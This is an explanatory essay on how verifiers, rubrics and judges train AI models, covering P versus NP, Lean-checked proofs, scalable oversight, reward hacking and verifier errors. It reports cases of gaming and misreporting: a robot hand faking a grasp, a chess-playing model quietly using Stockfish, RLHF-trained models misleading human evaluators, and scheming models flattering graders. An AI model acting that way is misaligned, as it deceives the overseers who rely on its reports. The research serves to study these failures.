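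Partial credit is another way to make success gradual. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward for the film quotation with one based on how many edits separated the model's text from the correct one. For an AIME problem, they had a language model give credit for each of five parts of a correct solution. They report that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. However, they could design these rewards because they already knew the answers. For an unsolved problem, a judge can only estimate which partial results are worth rewarding, and a wrong estimate may lead the learner away from the solution.

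## Whether a judge can assess what it cannot do

To reward progress on an unsolved problem, a judge has to recognise good work without knowing the solution. The hope that learners can outdo their judges rests on a short argument:

1. It is easier to recognise a good attempt than to make one.
2. The judge can reliably pick out the good attempts among those the learner will produce.
3. So training on the judge's verdicts can make the learner better at the task than the judge.

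The simulated robot's backflips fit this argument. Other tasks fit it less well, either because attempts are hard to check or because the judge makes mistakes on exactly the ones that matter.

### Finding a solution and checking one

People who think recognizing a solution is easier than finding one often appeal to NP, a class of problems from theoretical computer science. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. It is in P if a program can find the answer in polynomial time.

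The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a group of on/off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". With 100 switches and 400 conditions, checking a proposed setting takes at most 1,200 look-ups, while trying every setting could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰.

Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but P versus NP was still open in early November 2026, as Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). If P equaled NP, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

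In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a more specific conjecture about the gap between finding and checking. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm takes about

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. But this happens very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, the exponent is 0.97n for a million switches and still 0.16n for 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the best older one on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

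The refutation therefore narrows the gap in theory but leaves it very large. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, as still plausible, and proves that it is equivalent to ruling out any algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for every constant ε above zero. If the hypothesis is true, finding a solution to 3-SAT still takes far longer than polynomial time.

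The appeal to NP is also limited because only a "yes" needs to have short evidence. If a learner reports that no setting of the switches works, nobody knows a short way to confirm this in general. Many important judgements have this form, such as "this program has no security holes" or "this plan has no disastrous side effects". Confirming such a claim means ruling out every possible counterexample, though a single one is enough to refute it.

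### A program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects that the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. He gives a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

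Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, replied that P and NP classify problems, not particular ways of checking them. For a fixed problem, the judge may choose what counts as evidence. Suppose an algorithm A finds evidence whenever the answer is "yes" and reports failure whenever it is "no". The judge can then accept an empty page as evidence and run A itself. So if the judge can choose the method, checking is never harder than solving.

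Kosoy's argument answers the theoretical point, but it gives little help to a judge that cannot do the task, because Kosoy's judge checks the answer by solving the problem again. The argument also requires both sides to face the same problem, whereas in Wentworth's example the writer picks an easy program and the judge has to deal with any program.

A more practical remedy is to require evidence with each attempt. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard. If the person also submits the two primes, the judge can confirm them quickly. Similarly, someone who submits a program that halts can include a proof that it does, and the judge can reject any proof it can't follow. However, the judge will also reject good work whose merits are hard to demonstrate.

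Wentworth answers that judges send back only work they doubt, so they accept an attempt whose flaw is well hidden. He points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. One commenter replied that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. That chance has to be higher when a missed error can do more damage. A typo in a report does little harm, but a single hidden flaw in a bank's software may be enough to let a thief steal money.

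### What makes a task easy to check

Many everyday choices are not formally stated problems. A shopper who wants the refrigerator that will suit them best over the next ten years can't write down a test that every refrigerator passes or fails. More computing power wouldn't help, because there is nothing definite to compute. The same difficulty affects software. *The Verification Horizon* argues that checking coding agents' work has become harder than producing it, because people specify their intentions incompletely and every verifier is only a stand-in for those intentions.

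Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to check and to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdict closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The table applies these properties to four tasks.

| Property | Watertight bottle | Proof checked by computer | Medical plan | Research agenda |
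|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes | Yes, once the theorem is stated exactly | Partly, since patients weigh side effects differently | Experts often disagree |
| Speed | Under a minute | Usually seconds or minutes, longer for huge proofs | Months or years | Years or decades |
| Many at once | Yes, with enough test stands | Yes | Only in large trials | Hardly |
| Accuracy of the verdict | High, though a slow leak may escape notice | Very high | Low for one patient, who may recover anyway | Low, since luck and funding affect results |
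| Degrees of quality | Yes, by the amount of water lost | No, unless somebody defines partial results | Yes, for example by length of survival | Only rough ones |

A judge can easily check whether a bottle leaks by turning it upside down, but this doesn't show whether the plastic releases something harmful. A judge who rewards only watertightness gives a learner no reason to choose safe plastic.

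Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key or a good set of tests, anyone can mark an attempt in seconds. An answer key requires someone to have solved the problem, but tests often don't. Even with preparation, some tasks are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

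Wei derives a "verifier's law" from these properties, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The evidence is that AI has solved most published benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But Wei notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so this record contains few cases that could test whether AI is harder to train on hard-to-check tasks.

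Easy checking is also not enough for learning. The six-dial lock from earlier checks any combination instantly, but its pass/fail results give no clue to the right one. Wei suggests averaging pass/fail results over many examples to get a continuous score. This works across a set of problems if the learner can solve some of them, but it doesn't help with a single problem if every attempt fails.

### Checking a proof that nobody had

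The 3-SAT results show that a judge can assess work that nobody had been able to do. No one had the algorithm in advance, and by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or something stronger. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker can check a proof without being given a solution beforehand or being able to find one.

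These results are about judging and don't show how the models learned to find such proofs, or how much of that ability came from training on verdicts.

Lean leaves one judgement to others, which is whether the formal theorem means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and for n of 3 or more it rules out solutions to

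aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

A careless version in Lean might let a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean would still accept the statement as well-formed, but it would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement true but weaker than intended would be a bigger problem, because Lean could then accept a proof of it.

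Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes how this worked for 3-SAT. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper,

2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n),

which still refutes the hypothesis. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand. Both proofs measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, and Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, later reported machine checks that extend them to a model of an ordinary one.

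The statement isn't always so short. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would need to check. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one conjecture from 1960, the code proved a corollary instead. Someone who knew only that the code had passed could easily assume it proved the main theorem.

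A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. An AI system translating an argument into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the system has replaced a faulty step with a different one. Lean's acceptance therefore supports the formal theorem but not every line of the written proof.

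Accepting a proof also doesn't mean that people understand it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. For 3-SAT, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites.

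Checking a proof formally used to take far more work than writing an ordinary one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking them still took a powerful computer, since Xena's author ran out of memory on his own machine and needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But AI has greatly reduced the work of turning mathematics into a form that a program can check. Medicine and research planning have no equivalent of Lean, so their judges must rely on their own opinions or wait for results.

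### When the judge's opinions are part of the problem

A judge can be reliable on routine work and unreliable on hard work even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of faulty ones. If half of the attempts are correct, 95% of those it accepts are correct too. If only 1% are correct, the figure falls to

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%.

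Most of what training reinforces would then be faulty. The judge's errors on unfamiliar work may also be systematic, so averaging repeated judgements would not remove them.

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, raise this problem for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Many AI companies plan to have AI do much of this research. Josh Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research* (February 2025) summarises the objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Developers want AI to do the research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so if they reward the conclusions that seem right to them, the model will learn to repeat their mistakes convincingly. Clymer gives the example of AI researchers in 2021, who could not tell who was right in a long debate about how fast AI would advance, in which both sides made reasonable points.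 Grading an AI system's arguments might be just as hard.

Clymer replies that graders don't need correct opinions at the start if they can recognise good ways of forming opinions. He proposes to train agents as follows:

1. Give agents research questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.
2. Score how the agents respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties, instead of scoring their conclusions.
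3. Train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them debate important questions.
4. Test them on questions whose answers people already know. For example, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and check whether the agents can forecast later events or rediscover key results.

The last step matters most because it tests the agents against the world rather than the graders' opinions, but it covers only questions that somebody has settled. Clymer accepts that the agents have to carry over good habits from work people can grade to work they can't, and that this fails if an agent's real aim is to win approval. Such an agent would behave well on the gradable questions and tell people what they want to hear on the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research* likewise treats scheming, in which a model deliberately works against its developers, as an obstacle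 in addition to failures of evaluation.

Commenters doubted that graders can judge reasoning so well. One explained that "slop" means work that is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work, and said that finding an AI system's mistakes in mathematics could take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that training would reward agents for finding such mistakes, as far as people can identify them. Another commenter applied the proposed standard to Clymer, arguing that his reasons had changed a lot since an earlier conversation while his conclusions had hardly changed, so an AI agent in his place should get a negative reward. The example shows that a grader can criticise a way of reasoning without knowing the answer, but the criticism may be unfair, because someone can find better reasons for a true belief.

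The proposal is therefore most promising for questions that later events or experiments will settle, because developers can check whether highly graded reasoning leads to correct answers. A research agenda may take decades to prove right or wrong, leaving graders little to compare their verdicts with.

### Helping the judge

If the judge is too weak on its own, another system can help by pointing out problems for it to check. A security hole in a large program may take weeks to find but only minutes to confirm once it is pointed out. Research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors is called scalable oversight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), most discussion of it has been theoretical, but there have been some experiments.

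In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise computer code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew which criticisms were right. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real ones. Critiques help a judge with the flaws they mention, but the judge still has to decide what to conclude when the critic finds none.

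In a debate, each side criticizes the other's case before a judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two language models had the text, and each argued for a different answer. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and language-model judges 76%, compared with 48%. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story. A debate about a research agenda would have less evidence that could be checked this way, and both sides might be wrong.

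Help may not be enough when the judge is much weaker than the learner. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied oversight as a contest between a weaker and a stronger model, rated like chess players. They estimated that when the stronger model was rated 400 points higher, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debates, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a hidden weakness in code.

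Another approach is to train the judge on easy tasks and use it on hard ones. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a reward model only on human judgements of solutions to easier competition mathematics problems, then used it to score attempts at harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model answered 52.5% of the MATH500 problems correctly when it generated 1,024 solutions per problem and the reward model helped choose among them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such rewards reached 34.0%. These results are encouraging for tasks whose hard cases resemble the easy ones, as they do in school-level mathematics, but planning a new field of research may need different skills from those that graders can check on small exercises.

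In related work from 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 then typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It could outperform the weaker model because it already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do. Labels are instructive feedback, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning from judgements, but it shows that a model can outperform a supervisor that makes mistakes.

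Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. The problem suits automation because developers can hold back the correct answers and use them to measure how well each method works. It is therefore an alignment problem that meets most of Wei's conditions, unlike choosing which problems the field should work on.

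### Judging with a rubric

For tasks without a checker, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list criteria such as "the story has a clear plot". A language model reads an attempt and judges how well it meets the criteria. A rubric breaks one vague judgement into several narrower ones, but somebody has to choose the criteria, and the model still has to interpret them.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested the whole argument on short fiction, with the same model as learner and judge. They first measured whether the model could recognise better stories than it usually wrote. Let G be the average quality of a single story, and V(N) the average quality of the story that the model itself picks from N of its own. If

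V(N) − G > 0

for some N, judging is easier for the model than writing in a useful sense. The model compared every pair of stories and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, then judged the results. The picked stories beat single ones more than half the time even at N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

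They then used these judgements for training:

1. The learner writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion.
3. Each story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. A story that beats five of them gets 5/7, or about 0.71.
4. After every 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the rubric. It receives half of the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With three criteria, the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼.

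Comparisons provide a signal even when all eight stories are good, whereas absolute scores may all be near the maximum. The changing weights are meant to stop the learner from exploiting a fixed rubric. When Motwani and colleagues trained on only one criterion, overall story quality peaked at around 100 steps and then fell.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as judge on the FictionBench benchmark, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric. The trained model also won 40.0% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12.1%, and 27.9% of those with a 14-billion-parameter model, up from 1.8%.

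Since the judge was a copy of the original model, the learner became a better writer than its judge, but its win rate depended on the method. On FictionBench, comparisons without gradually introduced criteria still produced a 69.6% win rate, while gradually introduced criteria with absolute scores produced only 55.7%. On another benchmark, the win rate ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% depending on the order of the criteria. The judges' estimates of the gain on that benchmark also differed. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the trained model's stories a slightly lower rubric score than the original's (40.0 against 40.8), but chose them in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

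The method also worked on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria. It raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Absolute scores did almost as well as comparisons, with a gain of 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain this by saying that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check. They built their 13 training criteria from the benchmark's marking criteria, so part of the gain may come from learning what scores well on the benchmark. An answer can list every side effect and still recommend the wrong treatment, and finding that out would require following patients.

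## When the score rises but the task is not done

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure of the method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. In another task, people compared short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

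The evaluators knew what a grasp looks like, but from that camera angle they could not tell whether the hand was around the object or in front of it. Holding a hand in front of an object is also much easier than picking it up. Training made the approved movements more likely, whatever the reason for the approval, so the robot did not need any intent to deceive.

### A definition based on pairs of policies

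Researchers call a training score a proxy when it stands in for something harder to measure, the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the average total reward. Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse. For the robot, π could be a clumsy grasp that looks doubtful on camera, and π′ the hand held in front of the object.

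Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner.

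That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

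The definition therefore covers almost every imperfect score, even if training would never find the harmful policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition for scores that correlate with the true reward under some starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, such a score is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. The robot hand might not meet this condition, because a robot that moves at random hardly ever grasps anything either.

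### Errors, luck and unclear instructions

A wrong answer with a high score is reward hacking only if the scoring error is the reason the model keeps giving such answers. Suppose a student makes a slip in a long calculation and the examiner overlooks it. The mark is too high, but the student would have made the same slip under a stricter examiner, so the generous marking did not cause it. One way to test for reward hacking is to fix the score and continue training, since behaviour that depended on the flaw should then disappear.

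A lucky guess differs from the other cases because its answer is right. The condition on pairs of policies compares averages, so a single lucky success does not affect it.

When instructions are unclear, it is harder to tell whether a model is hacking. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess", and Astra scored only if it won. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish to choose its moves in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

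Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that required the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. Astra played five games without using the engine and lost them all. Hoang also tried 41 shorter changes and retested the five most promising. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

A win still scored 1 and a loss 0, so a model that did whatever scored best would have kept using the engine. This supports Hoang's view that Astra may have misunderstood an unstated rule instead of knowingly breaking it. However, a model that exploits every gap in its instructions but obeys explicit ones would behave the same way. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that users can't try dozens of wordings to see which one works, and that they need to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant. The experiment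 covers one model and one task, so it is weak evidence of how often released models cheat.

### Why selecting harder first helps and then harms

A flawed score can still be useful if the learner does not optimize it too far. Suppose that in best-of-n sampling the judge ranks ordinary attempts perfectly, but one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that earns it the top score, though its quality is only average. The table gives the average quality of the chosen attempt, in standard deviations above the model's average.

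| Attempts | Chance that the judge picks a trick | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

At first, more attempts mostly provide better ordinary attempts to choose from. Later, they mostly provide tricks. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and defined the true, or "gold", score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against these smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

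The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

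Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the score cannot explain the fall in true quality on their own. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An attempt that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true quality 2 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but attempts with higher scores are still better on average. For true quality to fall as the score rises, large errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring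 attempts, as with the tricks.

Later work found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

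Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far one should optimise with a given amount of data. In a simplified model, the true gain from M comparisons and a divergence of K is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers. (This version assumes that every answer in the comparisons could also answer the new prompt.) The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others. The best of 2M random answers is not much better than the best of M, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%. The divergence that the data can support also grows only with the logarithm of M.

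They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

### Misled people and misled models

In these experiments, the gold judge labelled the training data, but the researchers optimised for the smaller reward models' scores, so the gold score could still show the decline. If the people who check the results share the weaknesses of the training score, their approval may keep rising. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and the reward came from a model of human judgements.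 In the other, it wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. After the models were trained, approval rates rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 points for programs, but correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

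Later criticism has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. Wen replied that the set-up was realistic, but one commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, was not persuaded. The robot hand is still a clear case of misled evaluators, but the 2024 figures do not reliably estimate how much ordinary training misleads people.

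Language models that mark answers against rubrics have biases too. Normally, nobody can separate the effect of one bias from genuine improvement. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around this by adding a known bias to the reward. They added 0.5 to the judge's score when an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of four biases on two sets of tasks.

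In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On instruction-following tasks, this began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for format and step 478 for self-praise. The model began to exploit a bias sooner if the bias's feature was already more common in good answers than in poor ones, because ordinary training then made the feature more frequent beforehand.

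The hacked models also did worse on separate tests. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With the bonuses for words and for blessings, it rose only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so a developer who compared these two models only with the starting model would have seen an improvement. The experiment shows how a bias takes over once it exists, but not how strong the biases of real judges are.

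Rewards for models that work with images have similar gaps. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards and used a much larger model to label which answers were hacks. The table shows the share of answers labeled as hacks for a model with 2 billion parameters.

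| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only, which favours refusals | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| The same, plus keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| The same, plus a keyword check for visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

The check for visual evidence made matters worse, because the model could mention objects without recognising them. The extra verification helped on questions about charts, where a language model, rather than a keyword check, judged the evidence.

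Larger models hacked the reward less. When the reward was for form only, the rate on clear cases fell to 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. These rates depend on the larger model's judgement, which can also be wrong. Including a reference answer was the most effective change to the reward, but that isn't possible if nobody has one.

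### How accepted errors take over

Flattery doesn't affect a verifier that runs tests, but the verifier can still accept a program that fails on inputs the tests omit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze how such errors affect training. They divide a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

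Let c be the probability of a correct answer and h the probability of an accepted error. The verifier accepts an answer with probability a = c + h, and the share of errors among accepted answers is q = h/a. Training raises a, which does not distinguish between c and h. Since c = a(1 − q), a small change in correctness is

Δc = (1 − q)Δa − aΔq.

The first term is the gain from more answers being accepted, and the second is the loss from the shift towards errors. The score rises while correctness falls whenever aΔq is greater than (1 − q)Δa.

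Suppose a model chooses among three answers, one of each type, and training follows the exact gradient. It starts with 20% correct answers, 60% accepted errors and 20% rejected answers:

| Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 88% | 19% | 69% |
| 95% | 16% | 79% |
| 98% | 11% | 87% |

At the start, a rises at a rate of 0.0416 and q at a rate of 0.015. Wider acceptance therefore adds 0.25 × 0.0416 = 0.0104 to the rate of change in correctness, while the shift towards errors subtracts 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012. The shift occurs because this type of training strengthens the preference for each accepted answer in proportion to its probability, so the more common one makes up a growing share of accepted answers. If the model had started with 60% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, correctness would have risen to 87%.

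The outcome also depends on the learning rule. A model that perfectly copied its accepted answers, as in expert iteration, would keep their ratio of one correct answer to three errors, so 25% of its answers would be correct, slightly more than at the start.

Real models share their weights between all answers, so Moya and colleagues also derive a general condition. Let s_C, s_H and s_N be the directions of change in the weights that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share of errors, q, grows exactly when

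(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q |s_H − s_C|² > 0.

The first term compares two directions and is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same, so errors can contribute to more errors.

In one simulation, the first term starts at −1 and the second at 4q, so the share of errors initially grows if it is above 25%. When this share started at 10%, correctness and acceptance both improved. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. Changing only the rejected answers could make the decline begin earlier or prevent it, so if two models have the same scores and the same share of errors, one can still improve while the other gets worse.

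Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers had taught the model beforehand to copy the hint in some cases, so the experiment shows how errors spread, not how often models discover them.

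### What the training record cannot reveal

A developer might hope to spot the problem in the records of the training run. Moya and colleagues prove that the records alone are not enough. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, X and Y. In one possible world, X is correct and Y is an error, and in the other it is the reverse. Both training runs start from the same model and use the same random choices:

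1. The models write the same first answers.
2. The verifier gives them the same verdicts, because it accepts X and Y in both worlds.
3. The updates are therefore the same, so the models also write the same next answers.

The two records stay identical however long training runs. A program that reads only the record must give the same output in both worlds, so if it labels X as correct, it is wrong in one of them. The same argument applies to a world where both X and Y are correct, so the program can't reliably determine whether there are any errors. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, because making Y less likely reduces errors in one world but loses correct answers in the other.

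A penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much the probability of errors that the evaluator accepts can change. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty does not determine whether that probability goes up or down.

The proof assumes that the verifier stays the same, that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, and that any accepted answer might be right or wrong. The last assumption is the most important. In the digit task, anyone who reads the rule in the prompt can see that a copied hint is wrong. The record contains the prompt and the answer, but the reader also knows what the task requires, which rules out the world where the copied answer is right. A monitor with such knowledge can therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem.

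Without a known solution, people can't check answers against a key, but other knowledge may still help. Someone who doesn't know the fastest algorithm for a problem can still notice that a proposed one gives the wrong result on a small example. If Lean accepts a proof, the only remaining doubt is whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A research agenda is much harder to check, because people may have no independent way to tell a good agenda from one that merely appeals to the judge, and more verdicts from the same judge would not help them.

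### Audits and who can carry them out

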